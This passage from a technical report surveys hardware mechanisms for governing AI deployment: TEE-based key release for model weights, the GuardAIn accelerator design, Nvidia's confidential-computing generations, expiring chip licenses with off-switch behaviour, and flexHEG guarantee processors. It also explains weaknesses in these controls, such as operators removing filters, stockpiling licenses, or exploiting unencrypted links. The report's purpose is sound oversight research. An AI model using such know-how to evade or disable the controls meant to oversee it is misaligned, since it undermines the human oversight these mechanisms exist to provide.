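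Before each query, the isolated program checks with the custodian's server that the user has quota left. A user who has run out gets no further answers until the custodian grants more. The same check serves as the off-switch, because every query fails if the custodian shuts down its server. A network failure would have the same effect, which is a real risk for a borrower who depends on the model.

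The demonstration ran COVIDNet, a model for detecting signs of Covid-19 in chest X-rays. Counting queries works well for an image classifier because each query takes about the same amount of computation. A language model's answers can range from a few words to thousands, so its quota would have to count tokens or operations.

The demonstration in the Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) showed that a quota and an off-switch can work on another party's premises, using a processor already on the market. The system was not necessarily ready to deploy, because it ran on CPUs, which are slow for this purpose, and because some known attacks on the hardware needed countermeasures. The institute suggested that the United States might one day lease advanced models to allies in this way, which would protect the model from the ally and the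 ally's data from the model's owner.

### Who controls the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key service. The most convenient is the cloud provider's built-in service, which may already support rules about which TEEs can use a key. But an attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account can edit those rules and decrypt the weights. The provider could also bypass the rules.

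An owner that runs the service on its own machine avoids that risk but takes on a difficult engineering job. The service has to protect its keys, communicate over an outside network and check every attestation correctly. If it checks signatures incorrectly, an attacker can pass off a malicious program as the approved one.

The key service can also run inside the TEE, so that the key originates there and never leaves. RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five levels of security and recommends the top two for models with dangerous capabilities. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read the report as effectively requiring the key service to run inside the TEE at those two levels. This is awkward to build when the TEE has no persistent storage. One workaround is to keep the key in the TEE's encrypted memory and never switch the machine off.

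All this assumes that the owner wants the rule enforced. A developer that runs its own model has the unencrypted weights and controls the key service, so it can approve a version of the software without the filter. Key release restrains an operator who does not own the model. To restrain the owner too, a regulator would need a say in the release of the key, and no unencrypted copy of the weights could remain. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention two ways to ensure that no such copy remains: the owner could destroy the originals after encrypting them, or carry out the final stages of training inside a TEE, so that even its own staff never had direct access to the weights.

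### The key binds a model, not the hardware

The main limit of key release is that it controls only one encrypted model, not what else the hardware runs. The operator can restart the same pod with different software and run any weights it can get, including stolen weights or published ones such as DeepSeek V3's. Open models are commonly offered alongside protected ones, as in a product announcement from April 2026. IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026) reports that customers could try Google's Gemini models on their own premises, under confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs. The same partnership offers Nvidia's Nemotron models, whose weights are open.

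Key release can therefore support a rule that a particular model run only with its filter, only for certain customers or only up to a quota, but it cannot enforce a rule that a chip run only approved models or never train a model. How much it protects the public depends on how far the best secret models are ahead of the best open ones. Safeguards on a secret model make little difference to a misuser who can do what they want with an open one.

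Key release has a major advantage over mechanisms that control the chip itself because the companies that pay for it want it anyway. A company that has spent heavily on training a model has a strong reason to stop its customers from copying the weights. The same software could also enforce rules about filters or logs at little extra cost.

### Bringing the accelerator inside

For years, TEEs existed mainly in CPUs, but large models run on accelerators. Data has to travel between the two, and accelerators have debugging tools that can expose their memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two designs for dealing with these problems.

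In the native design, the accelerator has its own TEE. It receives encrypted weights and prompts, decrypts them in its private memory, encrypts the answers and turns off its debugging tools while it works. The CPU may also have a TEE, in which case it decrypts the data and re-encrypts it for the accelerator. Alternatively, the key can stay within the accelerator, and the CPU passes along data it cannot read. Nvidia's H100 supports the native design.

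In the bridged design, the accelerator either has no TEE or has one that the operator does not use, so the system attaches the accelerator to the CPU's TEE. The hardware might allow only certain CPU cores to communicate with the accelerator, or the TEE might cover a whole virtual machine (a software-defined computer within the physical one), including its connection to the accelerator. This design works with a wider range of hardware, but the weights cross from CPU to accelerator unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the approach "is not airtight", and the accelerator still needs protections such as isolated memory and disabled debugging.

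Whether the CPU or only the accelerator has a trusted execution environment (TEE) matters for usage rules, because a text filter has to run somewhere that the attestation covers. If the CPU has a TEE, the filter can run there as ordinary software and read the prompt and the answer as text. If only the accelerator has one, the filter has to run on the accelerator.

### GuardAIn: trusting only the accelerator

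*GUARDAIN* describes a system of this accelerator-only type that Dhar, Thorens and colleagues built at Huawei's research center in Zurich. They used an Ascend 910A, a Huawei accelerator with 32 cores for AI arithmetic and four small general-purpose cores. The design assumes that an attacker controls the entire host, including its operating system and drivers. The team added about 2,000 lines of code across the firmware, the driver and other software. They did not change the chip itself, so a manufacturer could in principle deliver such an update to chips it has already sold.

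The accelerator agrees on one key with the model's owner and a separate key with the user. The host copies the encrypted weights and the encrypted prompt into the accelerator's memory and gives the order to run. Before it decrypts anything, the accelerator removes the host's access to that memory. It then checks the list of tasks, decrypts the weights and the prompt in place, runs the model and encrypts the answer with the user's key. It lets the host read the region that holds the answer only after this encryption.

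Checking the list of tasks prevents an attack that encryption alone does not. On an ordinary system, the host sends the accelerator instructions step by step, so a malicious host could add an instruction to copy some of the weights into the answer. In GuardAIn, the model's owner computes an authentication code, a short tag that depends on a secret key, for each piece of code in the model and another for the whole sequence. The chip recomputes these codes and aborts if they do not match. Dhar and colleagues point out that an owner could include a step that rejects queries after a certain number, and that the same check would confirm that the step was still there. This would enforce a usage limit inside the accelerator, although they did not build one.

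GuardAIn slowed inference very little for models of a realistic size. With Llama models of 7 to 13 billion weights, handling one request at a time, it generally added less than 0.1% to the running time. With GPT-Neo, which has only 125 million weights, it added 16% for a prompt of 50 tokens but 0.91% for one of 2,000. Encryption time rises in proportion to the length of the prompt, while the model's own computation rises faster, so encryption takes up a smaller share of the running time as prompts get longer.

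Loading the model takes longer because the chip has to check and decrypt all the weights. For GPT-Neo, this added 0.17 seconds, or 50% to 71%, to the loading time. Operators usually load a model once and then serve many requests, so the delay matters little.

GuardAIn has substantial gaps. The host can still work out the model's structure, and only one customer can use a chip at a time. The security analysis is informal and excludes side channels, which are leaks through signals such as timing. GuardAIn also works only on a single chip. Dhar and colleagues explain that splitting a model across several chips would mean encrypting the partial results before each exchange. GuardAIn's four small cores can together encrypt at most 6.1 gigabytes a second, while the link between two chips carries 60 gigabytes a second. Software encryption would slow the link about tenfold, so they conclude that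 a pod needs dedicated encryption circuits.

### From one GPU to a pod

When a model runs on a whole pod, every accelerator has to attest, and so do the switches that join them. Otherwise an operator could insert one rigged device and use it to copy whatever the others sent it. The key service also has to establish that all the attestations come from the same pod. If a technician replaces a failed GPU, the new one has to attest before it receives any part of the model. Unless the data on the links is encrypted, someone with the right equipment could read it off the wires.

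Nvidia has closed these gaps over successive GPU generations. Hopper, which includes the H100, was the first with a TEE in the GPU. In confidential mode, a Hopper GPU sets aside a protected region of memory and blocks access to it from the CPU and from other GPUs on NVLink. This isolates a single GPU well but makes it harder to run a model that needs eight.

Nvidia later added a mode called Protected PCIe, which places eight Hopper GPUs and four switches inside one confidential virtual machine and includes both the GPUs and the switches in the attestation. For speed, the GPUs exchange unencrypted data over NVLink. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could expose this data, but adds that an attacker may struggle to find an instrument that can decode a proprietary link. According to Nvidia's release notes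 from August 2025, the mode works only on air-cooled systems in which all eight GPUs and all four switches belong to the same virtual machine.

Blackwell, the next generation, has circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed, but the software to use them came later. The August 2025 notes list the B200, a Blackwell GPU, as supporting confidential computing only as a single GPU. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, one user reported that NVLink disappeared when they set up a confidential machine with eight GPUs. Someone replied that they should wait for an upcoming release, and a user later confirmed that eight B200s worked with version 590 of the driver. In March 2026 Corvex (2026), a cloud company, announced that it had this setup in production, with encrypted links and attestation from both the CPUs and the GPUs. By July,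 Nvidia was saying that its B200 and B300 servers support confidential computing across up to eight GPUs.

This sequence explains why the literature is contradictory. Papers from 2025, and some from as late as April 2026, say that confidential computing does not yet work across several GPUs. That was true of encrypted links on Blackwell in August 2025, but it was out of date by spring 2026. The claim also overlooked Hopper's unencrypted mode.

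Nvidia's current generation extends the protection to a whole rack. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that the company announced this in January 2026 and expected its partners to have racks available in the second half of the year. Nvidia describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain that covers 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them. If it works as described, the rack can attest and receive a key as one unit, and a model too large for eight GPUs can stay encrypted everywhere outside the chips.

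| Generation | Largest confidential group | Traffic between GPUs | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 8 GPUs | Unencrypted | Available in one server layout |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 8 GPUs | Encrypted | In production at Corvex since March |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 72 GPUs | Encrypted, according to Nvidia | Racks in use; confidential use unconfirmed |

MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC* reports a company executive's statement that Nvidia was making more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month, or over 72,000 GPUs, and that Amazon and Google Cloud were using them in production. It does not mention whether any of those customers had turned on confidential mode. A customer can buy a rack with the feature without running a frontier model under it, and on Blackwell the software arrived well after the chips.

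Demand for the feature has still grown. Nvidia lists Dell and SpaceXAI among the companies that use it to protect model weights on customers' premises, and has announced that its confidential computing will support Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google's cloud. On October 21, 2026, Nvidia launched Confidential Bare Metal, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). It lets developers of frontier models run their models on dedicated servers owned by other companies. The developer operates and verifies the software, and the owner of the building is outside the protected boundary. A developer could also use this arrangement to keep its filters in place abroad, although Nvidia promotes it as protection for models and data.

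### What it costs to run

The best available figures for several GPUs come from Nvidia's own test, published in July 2026. Nvidia ran Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights, on a B300 server with confidential computing on and off. At one byte per weight, the model does not fit on one of these GPUs, so the results presumably include the slowdown from encrypted links between GPUs. The table shows the loss in tokens per second for answers of 1,024 tokens.

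| Requests at once | Loss with prompts of 1,024 tokens | Loss with prompts of 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Only two of the fourteen results reach the "98% of performance" that Nvidia advertises. The average loss is about 4%, so an operator would need roughly one extra pod for every 25 to do the same work. Nvidia attributes the loss mainly to the encryption each time the CPU sends a piece of work to the GPU, which reduces performance most when the pieces are small. This is consistent with the generally lower losses for long prompts.

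The comparison leaves out some overhead. Both runs used a virtual machine, so an operator who moves from an ordinary server may lose a little more performance. Nvidia lists the time a user waits for the first token among its measurements but leaves it out of its table. A filter that reads every prompt and answer would also need computing power, with or without a TEE.

Independent measurements of Blackwell servers with several GPUs, or of Rubin racks, are still hard to find. Corvex claims "near native performance" in its press release but gives no numbers, and the GuardAIn figures come from a team at the company that makes the chip. Still, even the worst performance loss in Nvidia's table is small enough to accept for protecting a model that cost a great deal to train. An operator who has no such model and would add the hardware only to satisfy a regulator might find a loss of several percent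 harder to accept.

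## Licenses that expire, and running ahead of the compliance check

Key release controls one encrypted model, whereas a license applies to the machines, so even an operator with stolen or published weights needs a license. The license is a small digital file that the chip reads, and O'Gara and colleagues distinguish it from the export license that a government grants to a seller. They follow Kulp and colleagues in dividing any licensing mechanism into three parts: the license, a meter that records how much the chip has done, and a throttling action that slows or stops the chip when its permission runs out.

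O'Gara and colleagues give a commercial example, Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licenses to unlock certain functions of a chip. Ansari describes how cloud platforms also license inference, by granting access to an organization, a project or a single API key (the credential a customer's program presents). A cloud company enforces those terms on its customers with software it can change, whereas a license in the chip would bind the company that runs the machines.

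### One renewal, step by step

The clearest account of the cycle is in Petrie's 2025 paper on embedded off-switches:

1. When the chip powers on, its usage allowance is zero. It generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once.
2. The chip's owner sends the nonce to the authorizer, which might be a national regulator or a group of countries that have signed a treaty.
3. If the authorizer approves, it signs a license for that nonce with its private key and sends the license back.
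4. The chip checks the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer has fixed in its circuits. It also checks that the license is for the right nonce.
5. If the license is valid, the chip adds a set amount to its allowance and starts work.
6. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the chip stops until another license arrives.

The nonce keeps the owner from using the same license twice, because a license for an earlier number does not match the current one. Petrie proposes 128-bit nonces and calculates that even after 36 trillion earlier licenses, the chance that a new nonce would match an old one is about 10<sup>-25</sup>.

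The messages can travel by any route, even through an owner who wants to cheat, because an altered or invented license fails the signature check. The chip also holds no secret, so an attacker who read every circuit in it would find only the public key, which doesn't help forge a license.

### Why silence has to mean "off"

Petrie builds the chip as a dead man's switch, so it stops unless it keeps receiving messages from the authorizer. An owner who blocks the messages therefore causes the chip to stop. If chips instead ran by default until the authorizer sent a "stop" command, an owner could defeat the command by unplugging a cable. Petrie points out that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection.

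This also makes the mechanism useful against theft. A thief gets only the allowance left in the stolen chips, and in Petrie's design even that disappears when the chips lose power. If an inspector finds that chips are missing, the authorizer can stop signing licenses for them without knowing where they went.

The drawback is that the chip cannot distinguish a refusal to renew its license from an accident. A broken network link, a failed server at the authorizer's office or a lost signing key would stop honest operators as well as dishonest ones.

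### The firmware version

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) aimed for a scheme that a manufacturer could deploy within a year, ideally as an update to chips already sold. He called it offline licensing, a term from the CNAS and RAND work of the same year. The chip needs a new license file from time to time but doesn't need a permanent connection.

The main version of this design does not use nonces. Each license contains a number of clock cycles, one chip's identity number, and a serial number. The firmware accepts a license only if the regulator's signature is valid, the chip's identity matches, the allowance is a sensible number, and the serial number is higher than any the chip has used. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they are the closest measure of running time. His sample license is for 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which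 would last a little under six days at two billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of a current data-center GPU.

Without a nonce, the chip doesn't have to send anything out before the regulator can sign a license. The owner collects the chips' identity numbers once, and Petrie suggests that an operator with no outside network could apply by email. The regulator can also issue several licenses in advance, which the machine stores and uses one after another.

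In exchange, the chip has to keep a record of used licenses in memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Ordinary flash memory is not good enough because, even if the chip signed its records, the owner could save an old copy, use a license, and then restore the copy. Petrie prefers eFuses, tiny links in the silicon that a chip can burn once and never repair, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them to spare. If it had 100, burned one for each license and stayed in service for five years, each license would have to last about 18 days. If a chip has no suitable memory, Petrie falls back on the nonce and has the chip request authorization each time it starts.

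Another problem is that owners can save licenses issued in advance. A company that expected trouble with the regulator could stockpile them and keep running its chips for months after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. Petrie proposes that the regulator grant more licenses only after receiving an attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones.

Petrie guessed that a team could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. For comparison, he cited the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, which had to recognize a particular kind of work rather than just count, as a license does. He inferred that the H100 already has the most important security features because Nvidia's documentation mentions secure boot and rollback protection, but he did not determine how much secure memory is free.

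The update is harder to get onto chips that customers already own, because somebody has to install it. Petrie suggests that governments could require it, or owners who refuse could lose their warranty or their favorable treatment in future purchases. Every later version also has to be secure. If the manufacturer signs one release with an exploitable flaw, an owner can keep that release and refuse the fix, unless the authorizer refuses to license chips that have not updated.

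### Thousands of locks in one chip

The firmware version relies on a single check in each chip. Petrie's 2025 design instead scatters thousands of circuits, which he calls security blocks, across the chip. Each block runs the full cycle separately, with its own nonce and allowance. It also does a simple job the chip needs, such as reading the first bit of an address and sending a packet of data left or right. When a block's allowance runs out, the block stops doing that job and the chip's results become useless.

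Most of a block consists of the circuit that checks signatures, which takes about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, and with some room for the rest, Petrie puts a block at no more than about 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would take up

(10,000 × 40,000) / (80 × 10<sup>9</sup>) = 0.5%

of the chip's transistors.

Petrie would also mix several kinds of block, so that discovering one weakness would not unlock them all. Some would use a counter instead of a random number generator, because it is hard to verify that a generator is trustworthy. Daily licenses for five years would then need about 2,000 one-time memory bits in each block. Others would use no cryptography. The authorizer would keep a copy of 10,000 secret bits stored in the block, and the nonce would specify 50 of them for the license to include. After about a hundred monthly licenses,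 an eavesdropper might know half the secret bits. On average, that leaves 25 of the next 50 to guess, or 2<sup>25</sup> possibilities. If the block delayed each attempt by one second, trying them all would take roughly a year.

Both of Petrie's schemes exist only as designs. The firmware version would reach users much sooner, and both could use the same license file format, so a regulator could start with firmware and move to the embedded blocks as new chips came into use.

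### Whether a chip runs, not what it runs

Petrie's firmware version is meant only to enable or disable chips, and licenses for particular model weights are left to future work, even for the embedded blocks. An operator with a valid license can therefore remove a safety filter or switch to a forbidden model, and the chip will keep running until its allowance runs out.

A license can still support such rules indirectly, because the authorizer may consider anything before signing. Petrie and colleagues call this discretionary enforcement and recommend it where the relevant conduct cannot be observed on the device. For example, a regulator could refuse to renew a license after a failed audit, a court judgment or a tip from an employee. They also describe narrower licenses that would be required only for certain actions, such as a very large training run.

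The same discretion makes licensing unpopular. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a current license for all use is in effect a remote off-switch. In the talk *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a US congressman said he wanted a licensing mechanism that would stop smuggled chips from operating. The bill he had just helped introduce required only that high-end chips be able to prove their location. Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, a US bill on chip location, replies that the bill's text rules out reading it as requiring a kill switch.

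*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China under which chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either country halt them at any time. According to a footnote, the technology might not be ready, and cruder kill switches may have to do at first. Expiring licenses would make it straightforward to give both countries this power, because each chip would require a signature from both and either could stop it by not signing.

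### Running before the check is finished

To enforce a usage rule through licensing, the authorizer has to make renewal depend on whether the operator kept the rule. Checking every use in advance would be most cautious, but the hardware has to run before the check is finished because a customer expects an answer in seconds and a thorough check may take hours.

This arrangement could be called "speculative licensing", although that is not an established term in the literature. Here it means that the hardware runs before anyone has checked its use, and further permission depends on the result of the check. The name is similar to speculative execution, in which an ordinary processor predicts which instructions it will need next, runs them early, and discards the results if the prediction was wrong.

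Petrie and Aarne briefly outline the idea without naming it. Their approach would combine firmware that needs occasional authorization with software that gathers evidence of how the operator used the accelerators. The authorizer could then withhold a license renewal until auditors received evidence that recent use complied with the rules. They think this might let an operator make credible promises about future use without changing the hardware.

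Under this condition the operator must supply the evidence. An operator who switches off the logging or loses the logs gets no new license, so missing evidence also leads to the pod being turned off. The license itself adds no information about what the pod did, and the quality of the evidence is a separate problem. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* drafts a verification system for rival states that could be added to existing equipment. A system of that kind might supply the evidence.

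The pod can also run ahead of a check by computing an answer but holding it back until the check passes. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), an Internet-Draft (a proposal for a technical standard that anyone may submit), states the principle as "Computation is not authority to release." The draft is about sensitive information that could help someone copy a model, but the principle applies equally to a harmful answer. In *flexHEG*, Davidad (the usual name of David Dalrymple, who originated the flexHEG concept) applies it to training. He suggests that the hardware could encrypt a new model's weights during training and release them only once the model has passed its safety evaluations.

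Withholding the output is closer to what a processor does in speculative execution, because a bad result never gets out. The withheld output takes little storage. At 200 kilobytes of text a second, the figure used earlier for a pod, six hours of answers come to about 4.3 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. The delay is the main obstacle. Waiting six hours might be acceptable for a company that has a million documents to summarize by the next day, but it would make a chatbot useless. Delays are even worse for AI agents, since each step depends on the result of the one before. If the check takes one minute, an agent that needs a hundred steps outside the pod is delayed by an hour and forty minutes.

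Withholding the license does not delay honest customers, but by the time the license runs out, everything the pod has produced has already left it. Withholding therefore limits the damage and penalizes the operator, who loses the income from the machines. The penalty could be much larger if the authorizer also refused to renew the licenses for all the operator's other pods.

An authorizer could use both a quick automated filter to decide whether each answer leaves the pod and a slower audit to decide whether the pod gets another license.

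### How long a violation can last

The exposure from withholding licenses is easy to calculate. Let *L* be the length of a license and *d* the delay between a violation and the result of the check on it. Suppose that the authorizer issues each license exactly when the previous one runs out, and that an operator starts to break the rule at time *t*. The authorizer finds out at *t* + *d*. In the worst case it has just signed a new license, and the operator can use the whole of it. The violation then stops at *t* + *d* + *L*, so it lasts for at most

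*L* + *d*

For example, let licenses last 24 hours and run out at midnight, and let checks take six hours. An operator who knows the timetable starts just after six in the evening. The result of the check arrives just after midnight, moments too late, and the pod keeps running until the following midnight. The violation has lasted 30 hours. At 50,000 tokens a second, the pod has produced

30 × 3,600 × 50,000 = 5.4 billion tokens

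or 1.8 million answers of three thousand tokens each. An operator who started at a random time would get 18 hours on average, which is *d* plus half of *L*.

These figures are illustrations, but the formula shows that shortening the license helps a great deal until it is much shorter than the check, and very little after that.

| License length | Checking delay | Longest violation | Tokens at 50,000 a second |
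|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 6 hours | 174 hours | 31.3 billion |
| 24 hours | 6 hours | 30 hours | 5.4 billion |
| 1 hour | 6 hours | 7 hours | 1.3 billion |
| 10 minutes | 6 hours | 6 hours 10 minutes | 1.1 billion |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 2 hours | 0.4 billion |

Whether 5.4 billion tokens is a lot depends on the rule. If the rule limits a pod's yearly volume, 30 hours is a third of one percent of the year. But one answer may be too many under a rule that forbids help with a biological weapon, and even a ten-minute license is too long. A ten-minute license also wouldn't stop a thief from copying the weights.

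The formula holds only if the operator has no stored licenses, since each would add its full length to the total, and if the allowance runs down with the clock. The allowance in Petrie's security blocks instead falls with each operation, so a chip that receives a license every day but does little work would build up a reserve. To prevent this, the authorizer would have to cap the allowance or make it expire at a set hour. An expiry time requires a clock that the owner cannot turn back, and Petrie and Aarne include accurate timekeeping among the requirements for their secure processor.

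The most doubtful assumption is that the check catches the violation. Suppose instead that it does so with probability *q* for each license period, independently of the others. The violation then survives 1/*q* periods on average, and the expected exposure is at most about

*L*/*q* + *d*

If *q* is 10%, daily licenses and a six-hour check allow up to 246 hours on average, or 44 billion tokens, with no longer any firm upper limit. Raising *q* to 50% would remove 192 of those hours, while eliminating the six-hour delay would remove only six.

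### Short licenses and outages

Short licenses stop a violator sooner, but they also leave honest operators less time to deal with a fault before it cuts off users who have done nothing wrong, such as a hospital or a bank. With 24-hour licenses that expire at different times on different pods, a six-hour failure at the authorizer would stop a quarter of all pods. With week-long licenses it would stop fewer than 4%, and with ten-minute licenses it would stop every pod within ten minutes.

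Petrie recommends licenses that last long enough, perhaps days, for someone to restore communication by another route. He mentions satellite links and, as a last resort, carrying the nonces and licenses on a storage device. The files are tiny, so the load on the system is small. But every data center the authorizer licensed would depend on it, and an attacker who wanted to disrupt them all could target the authorizer.

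A reserve is a better protection than a long license. Suppose that a chip renews while it still has *r* hours of allowance left. It can then survive any break in communication shorter than *r*, and the longest violation becomes *L* + *r* + *d*. Compare two schemes with a six-hour check:

| | License length | Reserve at renewal | Longest violation | Longest harmless outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal at expiry | 24 hours | None | 30 hours | None, if it begins at renewal |
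| Frequent renewal | 1 hour | 23 hours | 30 hours | 23 hours |

The exposure is the same in both cases. Frequent renewal requires 24 times as many messages but allows almost a day for repairs, so an authorizer should prefer many small licenses and a capped reserve to a few large ones.

Power cuts are harder to guard against. In both of Petrie's designs, the chip loses its unused allowance when it loses power. After a blackout, every chip in the building would need a new license before it could do any work, and the network may well be down too. Operators can get around this in the firmware version by keeping spare licenses on file, but a regulator has reason to fear such a stockpile. With nonces, the chip cannot request a license until it is running again.

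Mistaken refusals stop honest operators as well. If each decision carried a 1% chance of a wrongful refusal, a pod with daily licenses would lose its permission three or four times a year, and one with hourly licenses 88 times. Petrie and Aarne want false alarms to be rare, and they guess that operators would ordinarily accept a 1% or 2% increase in cost, or about 5% if regulation required it. A pod idle for 1% of the year loses less than four days, which a few bad outages would use up.

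An expired license could slow the chip instead of stopping it. O'Gara and colleagues' third component is a throttling action, and the throttles that Ma and colleagues simulated could reduce a chip to a fraction of its speed. A pod with an expired license might run at a tenth of its normal rate for a day while the parties sorted out the problem. If its normal rate were 50,000 tokens a second, that day would add 432 million tokens to the exposure. If the rule is about volume, that is a modest increase to accept in order to avoid sudden shutdowns.

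### Licensing a whole pod

Petrie's designs license individual chips, but an operator uses a pod as one machine. When a model needs all 72 accelerators, a single missing license stops the whole model. If each chip's renewal had a 0.1% chance of failing, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of the 72 would fail is

1 − 0.999<sup>72</sup> ≈ 7%

at every renewal. One license for the pod would remove this problem. It would also match the evidence, because an auditor who examines what a model did is examining the work of the pod and not of any one chip in it.

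Chips with embedded security blocks would send out many random numbers, called nonces, each time their licenses were renewed. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of nonces per chip and notes that this may worry the owners of data centers that are cut off from the internet. With 10,000 blocks per chip and 16 bytes per nonce, the total would be 160 kilobytes per chip and 11.5 megabytes per pod, about as much data as the text the pod produces in a minute. An owner cannot easily tell a random number from an encrypted secret. With daily renewals, smuggling out the weights of a large model this way would take over a century, but a password or a research idea would fit into a single renewal. A pod with one license needs only one 16-byte nonce per renewal.

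Davidad goes further and wants the mechanism to work over a link that carries data in but not out. The pod could not send out a nonce over such a link, so it would need serial numbers or a trusted clock to recognize an old message. He imagines an authority that broadcasts signed rules to all secure processors, perhaps every ten minutes, so it could respond quickly to an emergency. He also insists that the hardware should limit an owner's use only under published policies, with no hidden way to shut down inference. Under such a system, licenses could even become tradable. Davidad compares them to taxi medallions, in that the world might have only 50,000 permits to run advanced AI agents, and companies would bid for them.

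A pod license could also count something more useful than clock cycles. O'Gara and colleagues list energy and the volume of data on the links between chips as possible measures for a chip's meter. A meter at the edge of a pod could count the tokens that leave. A license for one billion tokens would then limit the exposure directly, whatever the pod's speed. With a six-hour check at 50,000 tokens a second, a violator could produce at most one billion tokens plus the 1.08 billion that leave during the check.

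A pod license would also have to bind accelerators that the owner removes from the pod, which calls for licensing at two levels. The authorizer would license the pod's secure processor for a day, and the secure processor would license each accelerator for a minute at a time. Accelerators removed from the pod would stop working within a minute, but the operator would need the outside network only once a day. The one-minute licenses would travel over short cables inside the rack, where outages are rare, but each accelerator would need its own lock.

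No detailed design for such a scheme appears to exist. The closest match is flexHEG. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) lists compliance with a licensing scheme among the rules a secure processor might enforce.

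## Secure processors that control what enters and leaves a pod

A licensed operator can still run any model, and key release protects only one encrypted model. To address this, the flexHEG proposals add a guarantee processor, a small separate computer that checks the accelerators' work and can stop it. Because it is separate, its rules apply whatever software or weights the operator loads onto the accelerators. How much it can enforce depends largely on where it is placed. For rules on inference, the most promising position is on the only path by which data can enter or leave the pod.

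### What the processor needs

A guarantee processor needs evidence of what the accelerators are doing. Petrie and Aarne suggest five sources: the contents of the accelerator's memory, the instructions that reach it, the traffic between accelerators, the chip's own performance counters, and its power consumption. They recommend combining several, because an operator would then have to falsify all of them consistently to hide what the accelerators are doing.

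The processor must also be able to block work, not just verify it, and it needs a trustworthy clock to enforce expiring licenses. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* places the clock under the same tamper detection as the rest of the device, with a power source that keeps working when the device is unplugged.

For signing and encryption, the processor needs private keys that the owner can't extract and a source of unpredictable random numbers. Petrie and Aarne also want it to store months of logs. Most of the logs could go in ordinary memory, as long as a small protected memory holds enough information to reveal any changes. Ideally the processor would have about as much computing power as one of the 192 main computing units in a Blackwell chip, so that it could repeat one unit's work and compare the results.

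The hardest requirement is that people who distrust one another must all be able to trust the processor. A small, slow chip helps because its designers can publish everything about it without revealing the secrets of a fast accelerator. Inspectors can then compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. Its uniform structure may make physical alterations easier to find, and auditors can read the configuration. Designers could also run the same instructions on three processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority, so that a single rigged processor could not approve a violation or shut down legitimate work.

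The software may be the easier part to secure. Davidad cites a 2013 to 2017 program at DARPA, the US military's research agency, which he thinks showed that engineers can eliminate exploitable bugs by proving mathematically that the code meets its specification. He is less certain that anyone can secure the hardware against physical and electromagnetic attacks. Proofs are much easier for short programs, but keeping programs short conflicts with flexHEG's aim of letting authorities load new kinds of rules without replacing the hardware, because each new rule adds code that someone has to check.

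### Where to put it

Petrie and Aarne compare several positions inside the server. The table also includes the edge of the pod, where a separate relay or switch could do the same job.

| Position | What the processor can read | What it can stop | Can it be added to existing machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator die | Everything in the chip and its memory | Any operation | Only as firmware that the chipmaker signs |
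| High-bandwidth memory | Weights and intermediate results | Access to the memory | No |
| Network card | Traffic through the card; perhaps the accelerator's memory | Traffic through the card | Yes, by replacing the card |
| Server control module | Power use; perhaps the accelerator's memory | The server's power supply | Yes, most easily |
| Edge of the pod | All traffic into and out of the pod | All traffic into and out of the pod | Yes, without changing the accelerators |

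A secure processor would have the best access if it were on the accelerator die. According to Davidad, the original flexHEG design used a separate chip only because the designers expected to demonstrate it with an existing Nvidia processor. A future accelerator could include an isolated secure processor on the same die, as many Intel chips do with their Management Engine. The small processors already in Nvidia's GPUs could do part of the job after a firmware update. However, auditors would then have to trust code running on a proprietary chip, and Nvidia's public documents don't define many details of its security hardware.

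High-bandwidth memory is a less obvious place for a secure processor. Today's memory chips have little or no computing ability, but Samsung and SK Hynix are trying to add some to improve efficiency. A processor in the memory could take snapshots of the weights and repeat a random sample of calculations. All leading accelerators use this kind of memory, which is simpler than they are, so one design might work for several brands of accelerator.

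Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising part for an outside company to modify. Nvidia's ConnectX-8 card can process 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second and already has programmable processors and encryption circuits. Amazon's Nitro cards already serve as a security boundary between customers' virtual machines. In a rack of 72 GPUs, though, traffic between the GPUs travels over NVLink and bypasses the network cards. A processor in the cards would therefore miss most of the traffic needed to monitor training, but it would be well placed to guard the rack as a whole.

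The server control module is a small plug-in board that technicians use to manage the machine. Operators can replace it without changing the motherboard, and a fault in it is less likely to slow the accelerators. But it is not on the main data path, so an owner could more easily feed it false readings.

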